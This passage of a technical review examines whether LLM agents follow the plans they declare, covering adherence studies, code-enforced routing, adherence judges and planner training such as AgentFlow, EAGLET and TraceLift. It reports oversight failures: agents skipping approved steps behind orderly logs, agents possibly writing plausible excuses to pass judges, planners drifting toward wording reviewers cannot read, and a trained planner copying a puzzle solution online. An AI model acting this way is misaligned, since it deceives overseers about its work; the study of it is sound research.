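The runs show which phases each model carried out and how success changed with the plan. The researchers suggest causes: habits from fine-tuning, a crowded context, memorized solutions and, for DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning that favours short-term reward. They tested the crowded context most directly, by adding the reminders. The suggestions about training are conjectures, because the study compares only finished models.

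DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come close to such a comparison because both started from the same base model, and DeepSeek-R1 then had far more reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely, scoring 0.76 on solved issues, compared with 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3. But the two models' other training data also differs, and DeepSeek-R1's lower score could come from its trouble with tool calls rather than a weaker tendency to follow plans.

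Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained software agents only on whether their patches passed the tests. One agent viewed a relevant file before its first edit 73% of the time, but tested after an edit only 30% of the time. Another agent, trained with a small extra reward for failed attempts that showed better debugging, solved more issues but had almost the same testing rate, 31%. Both agents were measured after reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show whether they tested more before it.

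### Training on correct answers and following instructions

Experiments in mathematics provide the missing comparison before and after training, though with simpler instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or staying under 500 words. Some problems had two or three instructions, and a response counted as compliant only if it followed all of them. The best model complied 50.7% of the time.

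They then trained four small models from the Qwen2.5 family with GRPO, rewarding correct answers:

| Model | Instructions followed: before | Instructions followed: after | Maths accuracy: before | Maths accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 20.7% | 32.6% |

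Compliance fell in all four models, but only Qwen2.5-7B's drop, from 67 problems to 44, is too large to be easily explained by chance. The other three each complied on two to eight fewer problems. The models also followed few instructions to begin with, so compliance had little room to fall.

Compliance also fell without reinforcement learning. When another copy of Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate long solutions from a stronger reasoning model, its compliance dropped from 16.0% to 7.9%. Later outcome training lowered it only to 7.6%. Imitating reasoning that ignores instructions may therefore reduce compliance as much as rewarding answers that ignore them.

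Fu and colleagues think length is part of the explanation, because long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. When they trained a different model with responses limited to about 1,000 tokens, its compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, and with a limit of 8,000 it fell to 14.3%. The shorter limit reduced accuracy, to 28.7% instead of 39.8%. Two intermediate limits left compliance close to where it started, so the trend isn't smooth.

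Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised the compliance of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. SWE-agent, however, succeeded more often with reminders, probably because the repair plan helps an agent fix bugs, while avoiding commas doesn't help a model solve equations. Whether adherence hurts performance probably depends on whether the approved steps are useful for the task.

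In a follow-up from August 2026, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues rewarded two models only for correct mathematics answers and tested them on general instruction-following prompts. The models became more consistent, following some instructions nearly always and others never, but showed no general decline. On one test, Qwen3-8B-Base's average compliance per response rose by 6.5 percentage points, while the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses complied fell by 9.8 points. The other model and a second test showed the same pattern.

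That loss could matter later because further training may not be able to restore an approved step once it becomes too rare, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments suggest. This could happen here even while average compliance improves.

Wei and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B-Base on problems from Fu and colleagues' benchmark. After training, correctness rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while compliance barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. Of the trained model's responses, 11.8% were both correct and compliant, about as many as expected if the two were unrelated (0.472 × 0.253 ≈ 0.119). This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two, although it comes from a single training run.

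*ReasonIF* (2025) may be the closest of these tests to plan following. It checks whether a model's reasoning, rather than its final answer, follows instructions such as those on language, format and length. None of the open models it tested complied more than 25% of the time, and compliance fell on harder tasks. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, training on correct answers also barely changed compliance on this benchmark, which went from 23.9% to 23.5%.

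Developers can also directly train models to follow instructions, and the reported loss in reasoning performance depends on the method. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, added this training after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model's score on a test of complex instructions rose by 17.4 points, while its score on one reasoning test rose by 3.2 points and on another fell by 1.2. Wei and colleagues also trained on instructions after mathematics, and found that mathematics performance dropped sharply unless they limited how far the model could change, which also reduced the gains in compliance. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trained models on reasoning edited as little as possible to make it comply. Of the methods it compared, this one transferred best to kinds of reasoning instruction that the models hadn't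 seen in training, with a small loss in mathematical accuracy.

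## Planning-as-Routing: enforcing a plan in code instead of in the prompt

SWE-agent's plan is text in a prompt, so a model can skip any part of it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested what changes when program code controls the order of work. They ran three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) under three conditions:

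1. No plan. The model works in a loop called ReAct, in which it reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and repeats.
2. Plan in the prompt. The model declares a planning mode and writes a plan, and the same ReAct loop receives the plan as text.
3. Planning-as-Routing. The model declares a mode, and a fixed program sends the task to an executor built for that mode.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one chore, the agent has to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, without knowing where the tomato is. The four modes would handle it like this:

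- Predefined: the agent writes a complete list, such as going to the fridge, taking the tomato, heating it and throwing it away. It can't change the list, even if the fridge is empty.
- Sequential: the agent does one step at a time and can revise the rest. After finding the fridge empty, it can add a search of the countertop.
- Hierarchical: an orchestrator splits the chore into subgoals, such as getting the tomato and heating it, then splits those into single actions and hands each to a worker.
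- Search: the agent writes competing plans, one assuming the tomato is in the fridge and another that it is on the countertop. It tries each in a freshly reset kitchen, and a language model picks the best attempt using criteria written beforehand.

Search mode needs an environment that the program can reset. An agent that has already sent a payment can't start again from the beginning.

### How often agents kept to a declared plan

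For the runs with a plan in the prompt, a rule-based program compared the plan with the agent's actions. It dropped any text that didn't describe an action, then looked for an action matching each remaining step. A run passed only if every step had a match in the declared order, although the agent could take extra actions in between. These are the shares of runs that passed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
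|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The abstract's range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma-4's 12%. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher figures on WebArena to short plans, which they say average under four steps. But their full results list averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps for WebArena and 4.8 to 5.7 for Mind2Web, so plan length doesn't explain the difference.

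Within a benchmark, agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 39% with four or five, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten, and 6% with more than ten. Some of this decline is due to the pass rule, since one missing step fails the whole run. An agent that carried out each step 90% of the time would pass 73% of three-step plans but only 39% of nine-step plans. The actual decline was steeper, and the limit of 24 actions per task may have contributed. Many of the long plans were also hierarchical, and agents rarely kept to hierarchical plans of any length.

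A failed check doesn't always mean the agent broke its commitment. The sequential mode lets an agent revise its plan, and DeepSeek-V4 declared that mode for at least 107 of the 134 household chores in every run. A search plan lists alternatives, so an agent has little reason to carry out all of them in one attempt. In one run of the tomato chore, the agent sensibly tried the fridge and then the countertop. It then spent most of its remaining actions opening, closing and examining the microwave, and never reached the garbage can.

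The check is also imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on 71 of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect). The program's kappa with each person was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

### Higher success, partly from extra attempts

According to the abstract, replacing the plan in the prompt with an executor built for a mode increased the success rate on household chores from 48% to 92%, and on software repair from 36% to 44%. Both figures are for DeepSeek-V4, and the higher number in each pair comes from applying the best of the four modes to every task. When the model chose the mode itself, it did less well:

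| DeepSeek-V4 | No plan | Plan in prompt | Model's choice of mode, enforced | Best single mode, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

Planning-as-Routing, as a complete system, helped DeepSeek-V4 a lot with household chores, slightly with software repair and hardly at all on websites. Gemma-4 gained more on software repair, rising from 12.7% without a plan to 25.7%.

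Search mode averaged 3.3 attempts per household chore, which gives it an advantage. To measure that advantage, Oota and colleagues ran the no-plan agent three times per chore and had the same kind of judge pick an attempt. This raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 44.0% to 52.6%. Even a perfect judge would have raised it only to 60.0%, so extra attempts account for at most about a third of search's gain. But on SWE-bench, three attempts without a plan scored 41.0% and search scored 40.0%, so extra attempts can explain all of search's gain there.

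The hierarchical mode makes only one attempt, but it generally uses more tokens and model calls than ReAct. No experiment gave ReAct the same number of tokens, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on SWE-bench comes from the structure.

Search's 91.8% is also weak evidence for enforcing plans, because the prompt for each attempt presents the candidate plan as a hint to ignore if it doesn't fit. The code ensures several attempts, each starting from a different idea, but doesn't make the agent follow any of the plans. The predefined mode, which comes closest to holding an agent to a fixed list of steps, scored 55.6% on ALFWorld and 37.2% on SWE-bench, not far above the 48.0% and 36.0% for a plan in the prompt.

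### Choosing the wrong mode or executing it badly

An agent can fail because it chose an unsuitable mode or because it executed a suitable one badly. To separate these causes, Oota and colleagues used *forced dispatch*: they ran every mode on every task, whatever the model had declared. Let $m_{i,p}$ be 1 if mode $p$ solves task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ tasks, the success rate of a single mode, and the rate for a chooser that always picks a mode that works, are

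$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_{i,p}, \qquad S_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_p m_{i,p}.$$

On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 solved 55.2% of the issues in at least one of the four modes. The declared mode solved 41.5%, and on another 13.7% it failed but a different mode succeeded. None of the four modes solved the remaining 44.8%.

Some of those failures come from run-to-run variation rather than the choice of mode. Trying all four modes gives the agent four chances at each issue. In three runs of the hierarchical mode alone, it solved 53.8% of the issues at least once, nearly as many as with all four modes. Much of the apparent benefit of choosing a better mode therefore probably comes from trying again.

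The models' choices also seem to have had little to do with the task. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's declared modes among the tasks, keeping the number of times it declared each one. The real declarations did between 2.5 percentage points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, and none of these differences was distinguishable from chance. Letting DeepSeek-V4 think before declaring a mode lowered its success on ALFWorld from 72.1% to 65.6%. Adding examples of tasks and the modes that had solved them raised the 65.6% to 81.2%, though the examples may just have shifted its general preference toward better modes.

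A person who approves such a declaration is therefore mostly approving the model's habit. Reading the plan may not help much either. A language model rated DeepSeek-V4's household plans from 0 to 3. Plans for the ordinary ReAct loop averaged 2.84 and plans for search averaged 2.53, although search succeeded almost twice as often. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's rating and its success was at most 0.18.

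### What can still happen inside a step

Oota and colleagues didn't apply their order check to the routed runs, because the code already fixes the order. A perfect order record therefore shows that the code worked, but not that the model did what each step required. The prompts for the predefined executor and the hierarchical workers call the assigned step "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the model to ignore it if the task needs something else.

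The study also measured how many planned steps the agents completed. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and it completed an average of 2.0. It completed the whole plan on only 0.5% of the issues, yet hierarchical planning was its most successful mode on that benchmark. On household chores, it completed 81% of the steps in hierarchical plans and the whole plan 37% of the time. Someone who approved a 14-step repair could get a log whose entries are all in the right order even though the agent never did most of the approved work.

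A stricter executor could test a condition before moving on, for example by refusing to start the disposal step until the tomato is hot. This works best when a program can check the condition, and is harder for a step such as "find the root cause". Even a completed step may not affect the final result. The repair agents in this study couldn't run tests, so the results don't show whether enforcing a testing step, which coding agents often skip, would produce better patches.

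The study did not train any of these agents on their results. If a developer trained a routed agent this way, training could still change much of what the model does in each step, because the model is told to treat steps as hints. If training also covered the choice of mode, it would probably make DeepSeek-V4 choose search more often on household chores, since the reward counts successes and does not penalize extra attempts.

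### Limiting what a step can see

Code can also control the information each step receives. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Task-Decoupled Planning, which does this without any training. A supervisor model divides a task into subtasks and records which ones need results from others. When a subtask is ready, a planner writes a short plan for it and an executor carries out the plan. Both see the overall request, the current subtask, the results it depends on and the actions taken so far within it, but not the history of unrelated subtasks.

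One example is a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The first subtask chooses the cities. Another then searches for flights and a third for accommodation, and the accommodation subtask does not receive the record of the flight search. When the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, it looks for other transport within the flight subtask, without changing the accommodation plan.

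This separation helps a reviewer, because a strange choice of hotel can't have come from something in the flight search. But the two subtasks share a budget. If the alternative transport is expensive, the accommodation search can't account for that unless the supervisor makes it depend on the flight result. The system's travel results don't show how serious this problem is, because every method did badly. Only 1 of the system's 120 plans met all the constraints with DeepSeek-V3.2, and none did with GPT-4o.

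Restricting what a model sees also doesn't restrict what it does. The planner is prompted to keep to its subtask, but nothing in the published design stops the executor from taking an action that belongs to another subtask. After each batch, the supervisor can add subtasks and rewrite or remove unfinished ones without asking a person. Anyone who had approved the original division would need to see those changes too.

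The clearest benefit was that the system wrote fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it wrote 82% fewer on research questions and 75% fewer on simulated science experiments than a method that revises one plan for the whole task, and it did better on both. Its success compared with ReAct was mixed. On the research questions, it answered 73% correctly with DeepSeek-V3.2, against ReAct's 72%, but 69% with GPT-4o, against ReAct's 73%. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the isolated steps followed their plans more closely.

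### Using a model to judge adherence

Since code can't easily tell whether a model has done an open-ended step properly, a developer can have another model read the record. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* uses separate judges to rate whether the agent met the user's goal, whether its plan was good and whether it followed the plan. The adherence judge gives a score from 0 to 3. To get a 3, the agent must complete every step and explicitly justify any departure by pointing to something unforeseen outside its control. Skipping a step counts against adherence even if it doesn't affect the final answer.

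In one example, an agent planned to find a climate report with its search tool. Instead, it tried to open a file whose name it had made up. A log of phases might record this as reading a source, but the judge can compare the action with the planned search.

The study tested the judge, which used Claude Sonnet 4, on 59 records of research agents in which people had marked 65 adherence errors. The judge caught 58 of those errors, but only 52% of the errors it flagged matched ones that people had marked. Some of the rest were real errors that the annotators had missed, so the judge's true precision is probably higher. Its scores agreed fairly well with people's (kappa 0.77). This kappa isn't directly comparable with the 0.31 and 0.34 for the household check, because the agents and the scoring differed.

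The adherence judge and the plan-quality judge mostly found different problems (kappa = 0.05). This supports scoring adherence and plan quality separately, and it means a high adherence score doesn't show that the plan itself is good.

Because the judge accepts justified departures, an agent could skip a step out of convenience and write a plausible excuse. A developer who relies on these scores should check some of the stated reasons against what the agent had seen when it changed course.

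## AgentFlow: training only the planner on final answers

Oota and colleagues fixed the order of work in code but didn't train any model on the results. AgentFlow also fixes the order in code, but it trains a model on the results. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed loop that calls four modules, which all start as the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training changes only the planner, which decides what to do on each pass through the loop.

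### One run through the loop

Each turn has four steps:

1. The planner reads the question, the list of tools and the memory of earlier turns. It picks one tool, writes a sub-goal for it and supplies the information it needs.
2. The executor writes a command for that tool and runs it.
3. The verifier reads the memory and judges whether it contains enough to answer the question.
4. A program adds the sub-goal, the command, the result and the verifier's assessment to the memory.

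If the verifier classifies the information as insufficient, the loop starts again. Otherwise, or when the turns run out, the generator writes an answer from the memory. The tools are Google search, Wikipedia search, a reader for a given web page, a tool that writes and runs short Python calculations, and a general-purpose language model.

One test question involves Helotiales, an order of fungi with an identification number in the botanical database Tropicos. The task is to find the check digit that number would have if it were an ISBN-10, the older kind of book number. The trained planner first chose Wikipedia, which returned nothing. On the second turn it chose Google, which returned 100370510. On the third, the command for the Python tool used an undefined variable, which caused an error. On the fourth, the command contained the number itself, and the tool multiplied each of the nine digits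 by its position, added the products to get 91, and divided by 11, leaving a remainder of 3. The fifth turn repeated the calculation. The verifier then stopped the run, and the generator correctly answered 3.

The untrained planner found the same number on its second turn. It then sent the Python tool the same failing request seven times and never got an answer.

### One score for every turn

During training, GPT-4o compares the final answer with the known one and scores it 1 or 0, under instructions to ignore all the reasoning steps. The system makes eight attempts at each question. The training rule, Flow-GRPO, calculates each attempt's advantage as GRPO does and assigns it to every planner turn in that attempt. The update also averages over the turns, so each turn in an attempt with advantage $A_i$ and $T_i$ turns has a weight of $A_i/T_i$. The other three modules' text affects the score,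 but training doesn't change those modules' parameters.

Li and colleagues prove that optimizing this objective is equivalent to optimizing each turn individually, with the final score as every turn's reward. This simplifies training because each turn becomes a separate example with its own context, but the proof doesn't show whether a given turn helped produce the final result.

Suppose the planner makes four attempts at the check digit question, with at most three turns each:

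| Attempt | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Score | Advantage | Weight per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds number | calculates digit | – | 1 | +1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | finds number | calculates digit | repeats calculation | 1 | +1 | +0.33 |
| 3 | finds number | tool error | same error | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | finds nothing | finds number | tool error | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |

The update makes the repeated calculation in attempt 2 more likely, even though repeating it adds nothing because the answer is already in the memory. The update for attempt 3 makes finding the number less likely, although the planner did that step correctly.

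Over many attempts, training still reinforces finding the number, because attempts that find it succeed more often. The repeated calculation is harder to correct. It happens only after the first calculation has worked, when the attempt will probably succeed whatever the planner does, and only the verifier can end the run. If all the planner's options at that point succeed equally often, their updates roughly cancel out, and training neither steadily encourages the repeat nor removes it. The larger weight per turn in attempt 1 may discourage some padding.

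Zhang's survey of orchestration traces, the event records of agent teams, explains why a team score can't identify which decision helped. Measuring a decision's effect requires comparing what happens with and without it from the same point in a run, but an ordinary run contains only the branch that the system took. Comparing all runs that include the decision with all those that don't mixes in every other difference between them. With only a team score, a message that rescues a run gets the same credit as a routine one. Zhang also argues, without a formal proof, that each decision's contribution becomes harder to distinguish from noise as a run gets longer. AgentFlow's training runs have at most three turns, which limits the problem, although the trained system can use up to ten.

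Some newer methods create the missing comparisons. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) samples several ways of dividing a task, then several ways for agents to collaborate on each division. Comparing outcomes within one division gives credit to the collaboration plan, and their average estimates how good the division is. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GiGPO, which groups turns that started in the same state in different attempts and compares what followed. In the example, GiGPO could compare the repeated calculation with other actions taken once the digit was known, which would show that the calculation made no difference.

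### What training improved

These are average accuracies over three trials, with GPT-4o answering without AgentFlow for comparison:

| Type of question | AgentFlow before training | AgentFlow after training | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (4 benchmarks) | 47.2% | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 17.2% | 33.1% | 17.3% |
| Mathematics (3 benchmarks) | 31.7% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
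| Science (2 benchmarks) | 56.5% | 63.5% | 45.5% |

The gains in the paper's abstract, such as 14.9 points on search, are measured against the best competing system, so they include the benefit of the loop and the tools. The first two columns isolate the effect of training the planner. Several of the test sets are small. On a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 40.0%, or seven more problems solved.

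Li and colleagues also tried other planners on six of the benchmarks without changing the rest of the system. The untrained planner averaged 38.5% accuracy, and replacing it with GPT-4o raised this to about 44%. Training the small model to imitate GPT-4o's planning lowered its accuracy to about 19%, while training it with Flow-GRPO instead raised its accuracy to about 56%.

Li and colleagues say imitation failed because it trains the planner to reproduce an expert's words whether or not they lead to a correct answer. A planner trained this way also doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. *NEWTON* (2026), which trains a planner for video generation with Flow-GRPO, cites the drop as a reason for training inside the running system. But the drop comes from only one attempt at imitation, and AgentFlow's planner may have overfitted to its examples. Plan-and-Act, described below, had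 a similar problem at first and largely fixed it with more data.

The planner's choice of tools also changed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's share of tool calls fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while Wikipedia's rose from zero to 59.8% and the web page reader's from zero to 19.5%. On 2Wiki, which needs broad factual knowledge, the planner used Google 42% more. Li and colleagues conclude that the planner learned which tools suit each task. That is plausible, but accuracy on MedQA rose only from 76% to 80%, so much of the change in tool use on MedQA may have made little difference to the answers. Anyone who had approved the system based on where it looked up medical facts would need to check it again.

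The reward also doesn't distinguish between solving a puzzle and finding its solution online. In one benchmark, the task is to write an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers. In one example, the untrained planner tried to calculate the answer for 1, 1, 1 and 13 and failed, while the trained planner searched for the puzzle on Google and copied the solution.

### What the frozen parts protect

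The verifier and generator are frozen, so the verifier can't learn to approve everything and the generator can't learn to ignore the memory. The program calls the verifier on every turn, so the planner can't skip that step. The memory keeps each command and result for a reviewer to read. Moonshot AI similarly froze the subagents while training the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5's agent swarm. Training the planner and executor together, as in ReMA, removes this protection. *WebAnchor* (2026) trains a planner first and then the executor, with a reward only for an exactly correct final answer. The executor is meant to follow the plan, but it would earn the full reward for a correct answer even if it ignored the plan.

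Freezing a module also preserves its faults. In another example, a question asks how long a trip to Earth at nearly the speed of light would take from an astronaut's point of view. The Python tool multiplied by the time dilation factor instead of dividing by it, and returned about 324 million years. The verifier passed this result, but the generator chose the correct option, 81 years, and described the calculation as correct. Li and colleagues list this run as a success. The run comes from testing, but a similar training attempt would also have scored 1. The update would then have reinforced the planner's turn, even though the answer can't have come from the calculation the planner requested.

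The planner's own wording is the least protected against becoming unclear to a reader. Training rewards any wording that gets the right behaviour from this particular executor and these tools, whether or not a reader would understand why it works. In the check digit run, the planner wrote the same sub-goal on the third and fourth turns, but one command failed and the other worked, and a reader couldn't tell why from the sub-goals. In a run on the 24 puzzle, the Python tool tried a single wrong expression in response to one request, then searched systematically in response to an almost identical one. The tools' language models run without randomness during training, so a lucky phrase would keep working and the update would keep reinforcing it. With enough training, the planner could end up writing sub-goals that get the right behaviour from its tools but give a reviewer little information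 about what it is doing.

Li and colleagues didn't test for this, but one result suggests it was limited. When they replaced the models inside two of the tools with GPT-4o, the trained system improved by 13 points on one search benchmark, 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1 on GAIA. A different model could therefore still interpret the planner's requests. A direct test would be to have people predict the tool's action from sub-goals the planner wrote before and after training.

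### Plan-and-Act: learning from synthetic plans

A planner can also learn from readable example plans. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains separate planner and executor models to carry out tasks on websites. To make the training data, another agent attempts web tasks, and a model judges the outcomes and keeps the successful attempts. GPT-4o then works backwards from each attempt to a plan, noting which clicks and entries belong to each step. Using these plans as examples, GPT-4o writes another 10,000 pairs of tasks and plans, then 5,000 more aimed at the planner's weaknesses.

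This training uses the final result only to choose which attempts to keep. The planner gets no reward for wording that happens to work on its executor, so its plans are less likely to drift away from ordinary language. But nobody carried out the extra 15,000 plans, so some may not work on the actual websites.

On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, the best-trained executor succeeded 37.0% of the time without a planner. Adding an untrained planner lowered this to 23.6%, probably because its plans didn't fit the websites. Training the planner on 1,113 plans lowered it further, to 20.6%, which Erdogan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. After the two large additions of synthetic plans, the success rate reached 43.6%, which is 11 more tasks than without a planner.

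Writing a new plan after every action raised success to 53.9%, and having both models reason before responding raised it to 57.6%. Replanning produced the larger gain, but it makes the plan harder for a person to approve, because someone who accepted the first version would have approved only the first action unless they also reviewed each new plan. Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when to replan, mainly to save time.

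### Rewarding a plan for how much it helps

A capable executor can finish a task despite a bad plan, and a reward for success would then reinforce the plan. To avoid this, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, compare runs with and without the plan. Their planner, EAGLET, writes one plan at the start of a task. It first imitates synthetic plans, then trains with GRPO against two frozen executors, a novice and an expert version of the same model. For executor $e$, let $c_e$ be the share of the task it completes with the plan and $c_e^0$ the share without it, and let $m_e$ and $n_e$ be the numbers of steps it takes. The reward is

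$$R = \sum_{e} \mathbf{1}[c_e > c_e^0]\,(1+\alpha)^{\,n_e - m_e},$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$, plus a point for correct format. The indicator is 1 if the plan helped and 0 if it didn't. If the novice fails after 20 steps on its own but succeeds in 15 with the plan, the plan earns $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, from the novice.

When an executor can already complete a task alone, a plan can't improve its result, so every plan earns zero from that executor. This removes the reward for useless plans, but it also means the formula doesn't discourage a plan that makes the executor fail any more than a useless one.

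On the household chores in ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 succeeded 75.5% of the time without a plan, 79.5% with its own plans and 84.0% with EAGLET's. When Si and colleagues instead rewarded the planner for one executor's success alone, the figure was 81.5%, so the comparison added only 2.5 points. EAGLET also helped models it hadn't trained with, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which improved from 73.4% to 83.9%. Plans that help several models are less likely to depend on one executor's quirks. Si and colleagues didn't measure whether the executors carried out the steps.

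### TraceLift: adding a score for quality

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combine measured benefit with a judgement of the planner's reasoning. In their system, TraceLift, a planner writes its reasoning for a mathematics or coding problem, and a frozen executor uses it to write the answer or program. A separate quality model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 without access to the executor's output. It was trained on 6,000 groups of examples, each with one good piece of reasoning and several versions with errors inserted by a model.

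For problem $P$ and reasoning $R$, the reward is

$$\mathcal{R}(P,R) = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q(P,R)\,\big(\hat p(P,R) - \hat p_0(P)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the score for the executor's result and $q$ is the quality score. The executor's success rate is $\hat p$ with the reasoning and $\hat p_0$ without it, each measured over three runs in the main experiments.

Suppose the result is correct and the quality score is 0.9. If the reasoning raises the executor's success from one run in three to all three, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.8. If the executor succeeds in all three runs with or without it, the reward is 0.5. If the reasoning lowers success from three runs to two, the reward is 0.35. TraceLift's formula therefore penalizes harmful reasoning, unlike EAGLET's.

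But multiplying the two scores has odd effects. When reasoning does harm, a higher quality score makes the penalty larger, so reasoning that did the same harm with a quality score of 0.2 would still earn 0.47. And on problems that the executor always solves alone, the quality score can't raise the reward. Sound and careless reasoning both earn 0.5 there if neither does harm, so training doesn't favor sound reasoning.

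Han and colleagues compared TraceLift with training on the executor's result alone. These are average success rates across four coding and four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Code: untrained | Code: result only | Code: TraceLift | Maths: untrained | Maths: result only | Maths: TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 46.5% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% | 12.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
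| Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

TraceLift did better in all six comparisons, though some differences are small. Using one or five comparison runs instead of three lowered Qwen2.5-7B's coding average to 53.8% or 53.2%, respectively. Han and colleagues suggest reasons for these drops, but chance could also explain variation of this size.

Rewarding quality directly, without the measured benefit, gave 51.6% on code, slightly less than ignoring quality altogether. Reasoning can get a high score from a quality model and still be too abstract or misleading for the executor. Removing the score for the final result gave 52.7%, partly because reasoning could then be rewarded for improving the executor's chances even when the result was wrong.

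TraceLift's planner also wrote shorter reasoning than the one trained only on results, averaging 136 tokens instead of 166, so its advantage didn't come from writing more. Han and colleagues checked whether the planner had become too specialised to its executor by having it solve mathematics problems alone. Qwen2.5-7B got 70.2% right after TraceLift and 65.6% after training only on results. This is good evidence that the reasoning was useful to more than the frozen executor. However, the planner and executor came from the same model family, so the test can't rule out habits that both models share but a person would find hard to follow.

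## Neural module networks and ReMA: components that stop doing their assigned work

AgentFlow trains only its planner, so training on the final score can't change the other modules. When every component learns from the final answer, any of them can stop doing its assigned job, as Ought warned. Researchers had measured this problem in neural module networks, an older kind of system, two years before Ought's post.

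A neural module network, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, answers a question by assembling small learned components, called modules, into a program. Each module is named for its job, such as "find", "filter" or "count". The modules usually learn together from the final answers, with no examples of what each one should output. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained modules do the jobs they are named for.

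In one of their examples, the network has to decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of some images. The program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

An object detector first proposes boxes around things in the images. The find module should give a high probability to every box with a dog in it, and the filter module should keep only the boxes with black dogs. The program then counts both sets and compares the counts.

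One dog in the example wasn't black, and the network correctly answered "False". But its find module had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that the module was finding and filtering in a single step. If the later modules had then worked as named, both counts would have covered only black dogs, and the network would have answered "True". So at least one other module must also have departed from its description.

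### Scoring each module against its name

To measure this, people marked the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. A selected box counts as correct if it overlaps a marked object closely enough. Precision $P$ is the share of the module's selected boxes that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of marked objects that it found, and the faithfulness score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

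A find module that selects one of two dogs and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector sometimes fails to propose a suitable box.

The researchers gave the networks the correct program for every sentence, so a low score can't be due to a bad decomposition. These are the results on NLVR2, a benchmark of sentences about pairs of images:

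| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with find and filter trained on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with other words hidden instead | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

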